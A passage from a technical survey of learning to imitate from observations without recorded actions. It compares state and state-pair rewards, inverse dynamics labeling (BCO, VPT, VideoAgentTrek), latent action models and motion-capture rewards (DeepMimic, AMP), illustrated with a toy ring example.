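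In a further comparison by Kim and colleagues, SMODICE failed to recover the demonstrator's behavior even when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. They attribute the failure to the gap in SMODICE's bound. But the measure of success also puts SMODICE at a disadvantage, because it compares the frequencies of state pairs and SMODICE tries to match only the frequencies of single states.

Both methods were then tested on the same four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant), with data from the public D4RL collection:

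| | SMODICE | LobsDICE |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 run without actions | 5 runs without actions |
| Good background data | Up to 200 runs of demonstrator quality | 100 runs of demonstrator quality (400 for HalfCheetah) |
| Other background data | About 1 million random steps | 100, 500 or 1,000 runs each of medium and random quality |
| Training runs | 3 | 5 |
| Final score (random = 0, demonstrator = 100) | At or near 100 on all four | About 100 on all four, with every mixture |

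Since the datasets differ, small differences between the scores would mean little. But a reward on single states was clearly good enough for these robots, whose states include speeds. SMODICE also did about as well as DemoDICE, a similar method that uses the demonstrator's actions.

The background data made this easier. In SMODICE's Hopper data, about 16% of the steps were of demonstrator quality and came with their actions, so the reward mainly had to distinguish them from the rest. But when Ma and colleagues set the reward R to zero everywhere, these steps got much less relative weight and the learner did significantly worse.

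Methods with the same form of reward can perform very differently because of the rest of their design. OPOLO scores pairs, as LobsDICE does, yet did much worse on all four robots. Kim and colleagues attribute this to OPOLO's unstable nested optimization and its reliance on value estimates for actions not in the data. In Ma and colleagues' tests, ORIL, an offline relative of GAIL, used the same kind of single-state discriminator as SMODICE. It failed to learn on some tasks and did worse than SMODICE on all the others except AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot walks through a U-shaped maze.

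Ma and colleagues then reversed half of the AntMaze background runs, so the robot walked from the goal back to the start. The robot passes through the same places both ways, so this tests how the methods handle direction. ORIL's performance collapsed, while SMODICE lost some performance but remained the best method. Both methods had the same information about direction, so the form of the reward cannot explain the difference. Ma and colleagues suggest that ORIL depends heavily on background data that fits the task.

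The choice of divergence can matter even more. In three further tasks, the demonstrations were 300 states in which the task was already complete, in no particular order. Ma and colleagues gave DemoDICE a single-state discriminator and compared it with SMODICE:

| Task | DemoDICE with single states | SMODICE |
|---|---|---|
| Move a point to one side of a square | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Put a kettle in place | 0.0 | 100.0 |
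| Put a microwave in the desired position | 0.1 | 60.3 |

DemoDICE uses a Kullback–Leibler penalty. SMODICE used a χ² penalty, which Ma and colleagues found more stable, although SMODICE did better with Kullback–Leibler on Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, also kept the reward on single states but replaced these divergences with a Wasserstein distance based on a learned measure of how far apart two states are. They report better results than several earlier methods.

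### Learning without a discriminator

SMODICE and LobsDICE still train a discriminator, and if it misjudges a state, every later stage inherits the mistake. For pairs there is a way around this. At α = 0, LobsDICE's objective contains the background average of exp(r(s,s') + γV(s') − V(s)). Since exp(r(s,s')) is the density ratio ρ_E(s,s')/ρ_O(s,s'), this average equals

Σ ρ_E(s,s') exp(γV(s') − V(s)).

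The ratio cancels, so one can estimate the new average directly from the demonstrator's pairs. With R(s), the same calculation gives an average over pairs in which the state comes from the demonstrator and the next state from the background policies. In a continuous task neither dataset contains such pairs, so this approach works only for rewards on pairs. However, the new average gives no information about V away from the demonstrations, where the learner has to judge most of the background steps, so a practical method must also use the background data.

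*A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues, 2025) introduces DILO, which also uses duality to avoid using a discriminator. DILO learns a utility function that estimates an action's effect, over many steps, on the divergence between the learner's visits and the demonstrator's. The background data shows what the learner's own actions lead to, so DILO doesn't need an inverse dynamics model to guess the demonstrator's actions. It trains only a policy and this utility function, which makes it about as complex as ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

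Sikchi and colleagues argue that discriminators and inverse dynamics models operate on one step at a time, and that their errors compound when a policy is trained on them. They report that DILO performs better than earlier methods, including with high-dimensional observations. These results support their training method but are not evidence for either form of reward, because DILO changes much more than the reward's input.

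Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2025), in *IOSTOM*, say that methods without a discriminator generally need substantially more data. Their own method matches state-pair frequencies and leaves actions out of the training objective entirely. It has two parts:

1. It learns an *implicit policy*, which gives the probability of each next state instead of each action. On the ring with the original demonstrator, this would be "from position 1, go to position 2".
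2. It then infers which of the learner's actions carry out the implicit policy, without training an inverse dynamics model.

Leaving out the actions makes the first part smaller and, according to Pham and colleagues, more stable. The usual ambiguity between gentle and forceful steps remains in the second part. When the dynamics are random, an implicit policy can also require outcomes that no choice of actions can produce. On the slippery ring, a gentle step fails one time in five, so no choice of clockwise steps keeps the agent in place half the time. Pham and colleagues report that IOSTOM substantially outperformed earlier methods and used data more efficiently. Some of the improvement may come from matching pairs, but IOSTOM introduced the implicit policy and the new way of inferring actions at the same time.

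### When single states are enough

If the true reward depends only on the recorded state, matching single states is enough, because a learner that visits each state as often as the demonstrator does earns the same total reward. Such a reward may be for standing upright, for having the kettle in the right place or, if the state includes velocity, for moving forward. The learner may take a different route through the same states, but this does not change its total reward.

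The clearest case for rewarding single states is when the demonstrations show only the goal. Ma and colleagues treat a set of success states as the record of an imaginary demonstrator that can jump to the goal in one step and stay there. The learner cannot jump, so it best matches this record by reaching the goal quickly and staying. In their small grid world, the goal made up about 91.5% of the learned policy's state measure, and no other state made up more than about 1%. A reward on pairs would be awkward here because 300 unordered snapshots contain no pairs of consecutive states.

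A reward on single states is also enough, whatever the true reward on pairs, if the state frequencies determine the pair frequencies, as they do in the corridor. This condition is hard to check for a robot, but a task that repeats itself is a sign that it may not hold.

Pairs are needed when the reward depends on a change that single states do not show. A single state with joint angles but no speeds, for example, does not show the direction of walking. Even with speeds, it does not show events such as the sharp turn at the crossing. The two frames must be close enough together to show the change and far enough apart for it to exceed the measurement error. If the recording leaves out something that affects what happens next, the reward may need a longer window of frames.

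When the learner and demonstrator have the same dynamics and there is enough data, rewards on state pairs are the safer choice, because a learner that matches the demonstrator's pairs also matches its states. Burnwal and colleagues find that methods for this setting typically match state transitions, while methods for a demonstrator with different dynamics match single states, because the learner may be unable to reproduce the demonstrator's transitions.

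## Inferring the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model

The methods so far do not use the demonstrator's actions, but one can also try to infer them with an inverse dynamics model. Once each pair of consecutive frames has an inferred action, one can apply behavioral cloning or GAIL as if the actions had been recorded, or fit a reward r(s,a) to the data.

### Behavioral Cloning from Observation

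Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, introduced the best-known version of this idea, BCO, which served as a baseline in several of the experiments above. It has four steps:

1. The learner tries random actions and records each state, action and next state.
2. A neural network learns from this record to predict a from s and s', by maximizing the average of log p(a|s,s').
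3. The program runs the network on each of the demonstrator's state pairs and keeps the most likely action as a label.
4. Behavioral cloning trains a policy on the demonstrator's states and these labels.

The learner does all its practice before the demonstration, so it can start imitating almost as soon as it receives one. The same model can be used for many tasks if its input is only the part of the state that describes the learner's body. In Reacher, for example, a simulated arm has to touch a target whose position changes from one episode to the next, and the model receives the state of the arm but not the position of the target.

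BCO's practice ranged from 1,000 steps for balancing a pole to 500,000 for the four-legged Ant. GAIL needed at least 40 times as many steps to match BCO's performance, even though it had the demonstrator's actions. With few demonstrations, BCO did much better than GAIL on Reacher and almost as well as GAIL on Ant. It did worse than the methods that had the actions on MountainCar, where a car has to reach a target point. These results are averages over twenty runs.

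An extended version, BCO(α), repeats the loop. In each round, the cloned policy acts to collect new data, the inverse dynamics model trains on that data, and the program relabels the demonstrations and clones a policy from the new labels. The parameter α sets the length of each round as a fraction of the original practice. Longer rounds produced better policies but lost much of the saving in practice steps. On Ant with five demonstrations, the extra practice came to about 600,000 steps at α = 0.002 and 3.4 million at α = 0.01.

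A model trained on a robot's practice would return motor commands for the walk in Motion #84, not the forces in the walker's muscles. It would return commands even for movements the robot cannot make, because a network gives some output for any pair of states.

### Why the labels depend on who collected the data

Call the policy that collected the training data π_x, with x for exploration. In its data, the triple (s,a,s') has frequency ρ_x(s) π_x(a|s) T(s'|s,a). Burnwal and colleagues define a policy's inverse dynamics as the frequency of the triple divided by the frequency of the pair (s,s'):

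P_x(a|s,s') = ρ_x(s) π_x(a|s) T(s'|s,a) / Σ_b ρ_x(s) π_x(b|s) T(s'|s,b)

The factor ρ_x(s) cancels, leaving the formula from the second section with π_x as the policy. This is Bayes' rule, with the exploration policy giving the prior probability of each action and the dynamics giving the likelihood of the observed result. With enough data, BCO's network approaches this distribution, which depends on how the exploration policy chooses actions in a state but not on how often it visits that state.

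If only one action can lead from s to s', the formula gives that action a probability of 1 under any exploration policy that ever tries it. For a clockwise pair on the ring, the probabilities depend only on the prior, so random exploration gives the gentle and the forceful step a probability of one half each.

If the program draws each label at random from these probabilities, it marks half of the demonstrator's steps as forceful, although only 10% are. The cloned policy then earns 0.75 per step, compared with 0.95 for the demonstrator. If the learner had tried forceful steps twice as often as gentle ones, the clone would earn 0.67.

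BCO labels each transition with the most likely action rather than drawing a label at random, but on the ring the two clockwise actions are equally likely. After 1,000 steps of practice, each position has about 83 gentle and 83 forceful clockwise steps on record, and whichever action happens to be slightly more frequent becomes every label for that position. If chance decides each position separately, the clone may use force at any number of the four positions, from none to all. Its reward is between 0.5 and 1 per step and averages 0.75 over many repetitions of the experiment.

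More demonstrations do not help, because the model gives each new clockwise pair the same label as before. The gap between the labels and the demonstrator's actual actions is an inverse dynamics disagreement between the demonstrator and the exploration policy.

### Repeating the loop

BCO(α) replaces the exploration policy with the cloned one, which changes the prior. This doesn't help on the ordinary ring, because if the clone uses force half the time, a model trained on its data again labels half the steps forceful. If the model instead gives each step its most likely label, a clone that happens to use force everywhere produces data in which every clockwise step is forceful, and later rounds can't correct the mistake.

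On the slippery ring, where a gentle step fails one time in five, the loop can recover the demonstrator's habits. The demonstrator stays put in 18% of its steps, and the model can label all of these gentle. For the other 82%, it has to weigh the two actions. If the current policy steps gently with probability g, and the program draws its labels at random, the next policy steps gently with probability

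g' = 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.8g / (1 − 0.2g).

Starting from g = 0.5, this gives 0.54 after one round and 0.73 after ten, and it slowly approaches the demonstrator's 0.9. The calculation is a case of *expectation maximization*, a standard statistical method for missing data. If each pair instead gets its most likely label, every clockwise pair gets the label "forceful", because a forceful step is the more likely explanation at g = 0.5. That lowers g to 0.18, where it stays in all later rounds.

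The formula for g' assumes that each round's model trains only on the latest policy's data. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) reports that the original BCO(α) does retrain this way, and that its model tends to get worse because early policies often take misleading actions. To fix this, the paper weighs the original exploration data against the new data. This protects the model from bad early policies, but on the ring it would also keep the original even mix of gentle and forceful steps in the prior.

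### Minecraft videos and human players

In 2022, a team at OpenAI used inverse dynamics to label video on a much larger scale. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, wanted a system to learn the video game Minecraft from recordings on the web, which show the screen but not the keys or the mouse. They decided against BCO's loop because its model can improve on an unfamiliar sequence only after the cloned policy has managed to perform something like it. They paid people to play instead, and recorded their inputs:

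1. An inverse dynamics model trained on up to 1,962 hours of this play.
2. A search found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, and a filter reduced this to about 70,000 hours of suitable play.
3. The model labeled the filtered videos. Its labels are random draws from its estimated probabilities.
4. A network with half a billion parameters learned by behavioral cloning to predict the labels from past frames.

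The labeling model uses later frames as well as earlier ones, so inferring what a player just did is much easier than the policy's task of predicting what the player will do next. Baker and colleagues found that the labeling model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy cloned from the same recordings. On held-out play, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. Policies trained on its labels showed little further improvement once the labeling model had been trained on about 100 hours of labeled play, which would cost around $2,000.

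Human players may have another advantage. Under Bayes' rule, their habits supply the prior, and these probably resemble the habits of the people in the videos more than random key presses would. On the ring, a model trained on walkers who step gently 90% of the time would label 90% of the demonstrator's clockwise steps gentle, which happens to be the right proportion. It would also label 90% gentle for a demonstrator who used force half the time. Testing the model on a new recording of the original walkers would not reveal this problem, because it could be right about 90% of their steps by always answering "gentle", even though the frames contain no information about force.

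Baker and colleagues saw signs that the paid Minecraft players differed from those in the web videos. As training on the videos continued, the policy's predictions kept improving for the videos but began to get worse for the paid players. The researchers suggest that the two groups played in different styles or that their recordings looked different.

The cloned policy learned to fell trees, swim and craft simple items, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further cloning on recordings of people building a house raised its crafting-table rate 213-fold. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues cloned videos of the early game, then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward.

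That last stage needed a reward, which the team wrote by hand, giving points for each item on the way to the pickaxe. This reward set the goal, while the model learned skills and a sensible way to explore from the 70,000 hours of inferred actions.

### Labeling for computer use and robots in 2025 and 2026

The same method suits screen recordings, since clicks and typing usually leave a visible trace. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) labeled 39,000 YouTube tutorials and obtained 1.52 million steps. Its inverse dynamics model has one part that detects when an action occurs and what type it is, and another that infers details such as the position of a click or the text typed. Both were trained on recordings with logs of mouse and keyboard events.

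After training on the labeled tutorials and then on human demonstrations, a model with seven billion parameters completed 15.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test on a real desktop. With the human demonstrations alone, it completed 9.3%. In the chart of results, the higher figure seems to include extra computation at test time, so the tutorials may account for somewhat less than the full gain. On a second test, which scores single steps, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 69.3%.

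Each labeled step also has a short statement of intent, such as scrolling down to find a settings button. GPT-5 wrote these statements from the inferred action, the screen before and after it, and the narrator's speech within a minute of it. The narration provides evidence of the user's purpose that is unavailable to an inverse dynamics model given only the screen. Where the narrator said nothing useful, GPT-5 guessed the intent from the screens and an action that the inverse dynamics model had estimated.

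*Watch and Learn* (2025) trains its model on pairs of successive screens and also labels web tutorials. The labeled tutorials can serve as training data, or a retrieval system can look up a relevant one while an agent works on a task.

Robotics researchers now often label generated videos with actions. *DreamGen* (2025) adapts a video generator to a particular robot, generates videos of the robot carrying out written instructions, and estimates the actions with an inverse dynamics model. This model receives neither the instructions nor the robot's joint readings, so that it captures only the robot's dynamics. But by Bayes' rule, the habits of whoever controlled the robot in the training data still affect the labels whenever several actions fit the images. This may do little harm here, because nobody performed the actions in a generated video, so there are no original actions to recover and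 any command that reproduces the movement will do.

Videos of people are harder to use because they contain no robot actions to infer. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) first turns the human video into a robot video. An inverse dynamics model, trained on recordings of people operating the robot remotely, then estimates the joint actions between frames. The model estimates the wrist's position less accurately than a direct reconstruction of the human hand does, so the method keeps the model's finger movements and corrects the wrist geometrically.

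*RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) estimates the path of the hand, rescales it to the robot's workspace and solves for the joint commands that follow it. The solver limits joint angles and speeds and requires smooth movement, so the commands for a jerky human movement would produce a smoother one. Because of these constraints, the paper treats the results as pseudo-labels, not as true robot commands.

How well the training data covers the learner's actions also matters. In *WoW* (2025), the inverse dynamics model's training data densely covers the space the robot's hand can reach, which should make unfamiliar movements rarer. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that errors in inferred labels accumulate at the edges of the training data, where reliable labels matter most. *VeriTouch* (2026) checks generated images and touch signals before inferring actions from them. Such checks can remove implausible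 videos, but a plausible video can still fit several actions.

### Learning a code for each change

BCO and VPT need recordings of actions before they can label anything. *Latent action models* postpone this step. They learn a short code for the change between two frames and connect the codes to real actions later. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which has three stages:

1. An inverse model turns a pair of frames (o,o') into a code z, and a forward model predicts o' from o and z. The two train together on videos without actions to make the prediction error as small as possible.
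2. A policy learns by cloning to predict the code from the current frame.
3. A decoder learns from a small set of recordings with actions to convert codes into real actions.

Both models receive the current frame, but only the inverse model receives the next one. Since the code is short, it has to summarize what changed. Ideally, this summary corresponds to the action.

LAPO (2023) learns codes in this way. Genie (2024) uses such codes as the controls of a *world model*, a network that generates the next frame of an interactive scene. LAPA (2025) uses such codes to train robot policies on video before training on the robot's own actions.

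On the ring, two codes are enough. The forward model needs only the direction to predict the next position, so one code comes to stand for clockwise and the other for counterclockwise. Gentle and forceful steps share a code, and a third code would not separate them because the frames don't show force. The decoder therefore splits the clockwise code between two actions in the proportions of its labeled examples. If these examples come from random practice, half of the decoded steps are forceful and the clone again earns 0.75. Latent codes thus move the dependence on the data-collecting policy from the first stage to the last.

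### When the background moves

A spare code could record something else that changes between frames, such as a shadow or a passer-by. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain why this is likely. The forward model has to predict the whole next frame, including the background. If the background changes unpredictably, the forward model can get information about the change only from the code, which is computed using the next frame. For linear models, they prove that in this case no code that minimizes the prediction error can be independent of the next background.

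A simplified linear model splits the change between frames into an effect of the action and a disturbance ε:

o' = o + (effect of the action) + ε

The average size of the disturbance is the probability that the background changes, multiplied by the average squared change in the image when it does. Suppose a robot's hand moves left or right at each step, which changes the image by a squared distance of 20. A lamp behind it switches on or off in 30% of steps, which changes the image by a squared distance of 200. The lamp contributes 0.3 × 200 = 60 on average, and the hand contributes 20. If the code is a single number, encoding the lamp reduces the prediction error more, so the code contains nothing about the hand.

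Lee and colleagues tested LAPA for this problem on real robot videos, each paired with a version that had the same movement but a different robot drawn in. They computed a code from the original's current frame and the altered version's next frame, then used the forward model to predict the next frame from that code and the original's current frame. A code for the movement alone would have produced the original robot in its new position. The prediction looked like the altered robot, so the code had carried over the appearance of the next frame and the forward model had copied it. On a standard scale of image similarity, the prediction matched the original's next frame 7.3 decibels worse than in normal use, but it matched the altered next frame only 1.9 decibels worse than the model normally did on the altered video.

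Moving backgrounds also make the resulting policies worse. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports that LAPO's performance on simulated control tasks fell by a factor of 2.7 when videos played in the background, and by a factor of 4.4 when the camera position and colors also varied. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), LAPO did worse under such conditions than either cloning the few recordings that included actions or using them to train an ordinary inverse dynamics model.

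Several remedies work at least in part:

- **Less sensitive images.** One can replace raw pixels with the output of a pretrained vision network. If this reduced the lamp's contribution from 60 to 6, the hand would dominate the code. On robot videos, a latent action model built on the vision network DINOv2 focused on the objects and the gripper, where a pixel-based one often focused on the background.
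- **Separate objects.** *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* isolates the relevant objects before it learns the codes. One version kept an improvement of about 50% over LAPO under the harder conditions, while another fell from 50% to 26%.
- **Two backgrounds.** If recordings show the same movement against two backgrounds, a code from one has to predict the next frame of the other. Only changes common to both are useful for this.
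- **A few action labels.** The code also has to predict the real action where a recording includes it. Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves, can serve as a substitute.

In a small grid world with random flicker in one row, Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary latent action model encoded more of the flicker as it got stronger. Models trained with paired backgrounds or action labels did not encode it at any strength. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, action labels also significantly improved the policies, but only to a normalized score of 0.44, so much of the lost performance was not recovered. *Segment to Focus* tries to find a remedy that needs no action labels while the latent actions are being learned.

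These remedies make the code follow the visible movement more closely, but none of them could separate gentle from forceful steps on the ring. Even when action labels guide the training, the code is computed from two frames, and those frames are the same for both actions.

### Finding actions through a forward model

A learner can also look for its actions without any labels or codes. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* introduces a method of this kind, Unsupervised Imitation Learning from Observation (UfO). It trains a policy π together with a forward model G, as MobILE does. The main stage alternates between two steps:

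1. With G fixed, the policy changes so that the predicted next state G(s, π(s)) comes closer to the demonstrator's next state s', for every pair in the demonstrations.
2. With the policy fixed, the learner acts in its environment, and G trains on the results.

As the policy improves, the learner visits states more like the demonstrator's, and G becomes more accurate there, which in turn improves the policy. An adversarial stage follows, in which a discriminator compares whole sequences of state changes. The paper limits this stage to ten passes so that the policy does not forget what it has learned or begin to copy the demonstrator blindly.

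The test used five simulated tasks and 10,000 new starting states. The scores below are averages over the five tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. CILO is a more recent method that also infers actions with an inverse dynamics model and clones them.

| Method | How it deals with missing actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| UfO | Forward model | 1.02 |
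| CILO | Inverse dynamics model | 1.01 |
| OPOLO | Matches state pairs | 0.99 |
| GAIfO | Matches state pairs | 0.66 |
| BCO | Inverse dynamics model | 0.59 |

UfO's lead over CILO is small, and the reported spread is across starting states, not repeated training runs. CILO's result suggests that BCO's low score is due more to its simple design than to labeling itself. UfO's clearest advantage was on HalfCheetah, where it scored 9,960 against the demonstrator's 9,512. Most of this came from the main stage, which reached 9,820 without the adversarial stage.

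A forward model removes the exploration policy from the calculation, and the paper points out that UfO does not need each state pair to have a unique action. But UfO still has to pick an action. On the ring, a gentle and a forceful clockwise step both lead to the demonstrator's next position, so the error in the first step is zero for either. The policy's initial weights and the course of training determine which one it learns.

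### What inferred actions add to a reward

Suppose the aim is a reward r(s,a) and not just a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning needs the demonstrator's average of each candidate reward, which one can now calculate from the labels:

Σ ρ_E(s,s') Σₐ P_x(a|s,s') r(s,a)

The inner sum depends only on s and s', so we can write it as r̂(s,s'). The demonstrator's average is then Σ ρ_E(s,s') r̂(s,s'), the average of a state-transition reward. Although the candidate reward takes actions as input, the demonstrations can therefore influence it only through their state pairs. Everything else comes from P_x, which depends on the learner's dynamics and the exploration policy.

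Under the model of noisy choice from the second section, the fitted difference in reward between a gentle and a forceful step is the logarithm of the ratio in which they appear among the labels:

| Source of the labels | Gentle : forceful | Reward for gentle minus reward for forceful |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's recorded actions | 9 : 1 | 2.2 |
| Exploration with an even mix | 1 : 1 | 0 |
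| Exploration with twice as many forceful steps | 1 : 2 | −0.7 |

The last reward would favor force, although the demonstrator avoided it. Labeling each step with its most likely action would give an even more extreme result, because every step from a given position would get the same label and the fitted difference would have no limit.

Wrong action labels can produce a worse policy than no labels. Suppose a learner on the ring always steps gently, which is the best policy under the true reward. GAIfO doesn't change this policy, because its state pairs already match the demonstrator's. If GAIL trains on the labels from the even mix, a gentle step from position 1 makes up 1/8 of the demonstrator's data and 1/4 of the learner's, so its log density ratio is log ½, or about −0.7. A forceful step appears only in the demonstrator's data, so it gets a very high reward. GAIL would increase the learner's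 use of forceful steps until they made up half of its steps, and its true reward would fall from 1 to 0.75 per step.

When a state pair determines the action, the inferred labels are correct for any exploration policy that covers the necessary actions, and the fitted r(s,a) is as good as one from recorded actions. The labels also add information about which of the learner's commands produce which movements. With a reward on commands, the learner can compare commands before carrying one out, whereas a reward on state pairs requires the next state or a prediction of it.

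If the labeling model was trained on people's actions, as in VPT, its labels also reflect those people's preferences. On the ring, the fitted reward would include their dislike of force as if it were the demonstrator's. Labels from a solver that requires smooth movement would likewise produce a reward for smoothness, whether or not the person in the video cared about it.

Some recent systems use inferred actions in a reward without claiming to recover anyone's preferences. According to *VeriTouch*, a system called EVA infers the actions in generated robot videos and gives a higher reward when they are smooth and stay within limits on speed and acceleration. *WoW* has a robot carry out the inferred actions and bases the reward on whether they are physically feasible. Both use the reward to improve the video generator. The standards are the designers' own, and the inferred actions only supply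 the quantity to be measured. (Rewards computed directly from video skip the actions altogether.)

If a reward is meant to describe the demonstrator, one can test how much the action labels contributed to it by training a second inverse dynamics model on data from a different exploration policy, relabeling the same demonstrations and refitting the reward. On the ring, the preference for clockwise over counterclockwise steps would stay the same, but the preference between gentle and forceful steps would change with the exploration policy.

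## Rewards from motion capture

Researchers who train animated characters or robots from motion capture rarely infer the demonstrator's actions. They usually compute a reward from the recorded movement and let the learner find its own motor commands through reinforcement learning. A recording such as Motion #84 goes through five steps:

1. Cameras track markers on the walker's body.
2. A program fits a skeleton to the markers by finding the joint angles in each frame that bring it closest to the measured positions.
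3. *Retargeting* converts the skeleton's motion into a motion for the learner's body, which usually has different proportions.
4. Another program resamples the motion to the learner's control rate and computes features for each frame, such as joint velocities and the positions of the hands and feet.
5. The reward compares these features with the learner's.

The simplest form of retargeting copies the joint angles. *DeepMimic* (2018), a system that trains simulated characters to imitate motion clips, copied them from a 45 kg humanoid to a model of the 170 kg Atlas robot. New policies trained on the copied clips scored 0.85 for running and 0.63 for a backflip, on a scale from 0 to 1. The humanoid's policies scored about 0.01 on both when they controlled the Atlas.

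Copying a person's joint angles to a robot causes problems when their proportions differ. Suppose the person's legs are 0.9 m long and the robot's are 0.6 m. If the robot also copies the height of the pelvis, its feet hang 30 cm above the floor. Lowering the pelvis fixes this, but the same leg angles give steps only two thirds as long, so the robot has to take more steps or fall behind the person.

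### Tracking a clip frame by frame

*DeepMimic* uses a hand-written reward that compares the character with one target frame at a time. The reward has four terms, each of the form exp(−k × error), where the error is a sum of squared differences. A term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows. The last two columns of the table show an example for a walker slightly off its target.

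| Term | Weight | k | Example error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rotations | 0.65 | 2 | Both knees off by 0.3 radians | 0.70 |
| Joint velocities | 0.10 | 0.1 | Both knees off by 1 radian per second | 0.82 |
| Positions of hands and feet | 0.15 | 40 | Both feet off by 10 cm | 0.45 |
| Center of mass | 0.10 | 10 | Off by 5 cm | 0.98 |

The weighted sum is 0.70. The paper writes this reward as a function of the state and the action, but none of its terms includes the action.

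Since the target changes from frame to frame, the reward needs a time index. *DeepMimic* adds to the state a *phase variable* that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and resets if the motion repeats. With the phase, a reward on single states can depend on the order of events. Suppose a clip of the ring's demonstrator starts at position 1, so the targets are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A counterclockwise learner that also starts at 1 visits 1, 4, 3 and 2, and matches only two of the four targets. At the crossing in Motion #84, the phase would show which loop comes next.

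The drawback is that the targets advance at a fixed pace, so if a push delays the walker by half a second, it has to catch up. *DeepMimic* lists this as a limitation and suggests that a policy free to adjust its timing might recover more naturally.

Two further rules turned out to be crucial for acrobatic skills. Training episodes start from random frames of the clip, and they end as soon as the head or torso touches the ground. Without early endings, the backflip score fell from 0.79 to 0.38, and characters could learn to lie on the ground and mime the motion. Without random starting frames, the score was still 0.73, but the character only made a small backward hop and never flipped. So the reward can be nearly as high for a failed backflip as for a real one. (Most of these figures come from a single training run.)

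A tracking reward can also be combined with a task reward. In a task that involved throwing a ball at a target, characters trained only to imitate a baseball pitch hit the target in 5% of trials, while those trained with both rewards hit it in 75%. Characters trained with the task reward alone succeeded in 93% of trials, but they did so by running at the target with the ball in hand.

### Partial states from a different body

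A discriminator can replace both the hand-written comparison and the time index. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017) did this a year before GAIfO. Its discriminator scores single states that include velocities, and the reward is GAIL's −log(1 − D).

Merel and colleagues first used demonstrations from simulated policies so they could measure success under the true reward. A two-dimensional walker learned equally well with and without the demonstrator's actions. In a second test, a three-link arm learned to reach for targets from demonstrations by a two-link arm. The arms have different numbers of joints, so the discriminator received only the vector from the tip of the arm to the target. Merel and colleagues point out that naively using actions recorded from a different body would be harmful.

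They then trained a humanoid with 56 motorized joint angles on less than 30 seconds of human walking. They took its limb lengths from one of the people recorded and chose plausible values for its other proportions and its strength. After very limited preprocessing, feet in the clips still sank into the floor or floated above it.

The researchers first gave the discriminator all the joint angles and velocities, and the learner's arms moved jerkily. They suspect that small errors at each joint add up along the chain from the torso to the hands. They then restricted the discriminator to the motion of the pelvis and the vectors from the pelvis to the hands, feet and head. The walking looked much better, though they had no objective measure of its quality. These features depend less on the exact body and let the learner find joint angles that suit its own.

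### A learned score for pairs of frames

*AMP* (Adversarial Motion Priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach into a widely used method. Its discriminator scores state pairs, as GAIfO's does, but only has to assess the style of the movement because a separate reward specifies the task.

It receives the following features for both frames:

- the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis
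- the rotation and velocity of each joint
- the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis.

None of these features gives the character's position in the room. A character trained with AMP on Motion #84 would therefore learn to walk like the person, but would need a separate task reward to follow the figure of eight. *DeepMimic* tracks the hands, feet and center of mass, so its reward includes the path.

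To keep an overconfident discriminator from leaving the policy without guidance, Peng and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with a *least-squares loss*, which trains D to output 1 for the demonstrator's pairs and −1 for the learner's:

E_E[(D(s,s') − 1)²] + E_π[(D(s,s') + 1)²] + (w/2) E_E[‖∇D(s,s')‖²]

The last term is a gradient penalty with w = 10. It flattens D around the demonstrator's data, so that a learner already close to the data is not pushed past it. In tests that removed one component at a time, this penalty was the most important component. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final motions had visible flaws.

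Leaving the penalty aside, one can find the ideal score for a pair by setting the derivative of the loss to zero:

D* = (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The program converts the score into a style reward between 0 and 1:

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

When the learner goes clockwise half the time on the ring, each clockwise pair makes up 1/4 of the demonstrator's data and 1/8 of the learner's, so its score is 1/3 and its style reward is 0.89. A counterclockwise pair has a score of −1 and a reward of 0. Once the learner always goes clockwise, the score is 0 and each step earns 0.75.

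The total reward is a weighted sum:

r = 0.5 r_task + 0.5 r_style

For an example, take the task reward that *DeepMimic* uses for moving in a given direction, exp(−2.5 × (shortfall in speed)²). Suppose the target speed is 2.5 m/s:

| Behavior | Task reward | Score D | Style reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gait at 2 m/s | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Flailing run at 2.5 m/s | 1 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

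With equal weights, the two gaits score almost the same. With weights of 0.35 for the task and 0.65 for style, the natural gait would score 0.73 and the other 0.58. By setting these weights, the designer decides how much task performance to give up for the style that the motion data defines.

### Variety, accuracy and mode collapse

AMP's main advantage is that it can learn from many clips without anyone choosing which one to follow. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running from eight people, a simulated humanoid learned to change gait as its target speed rose, and scored 0.90 on the task. With walking clips alone, it never ran and scored 0.46. Another character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no clip contained both actions.

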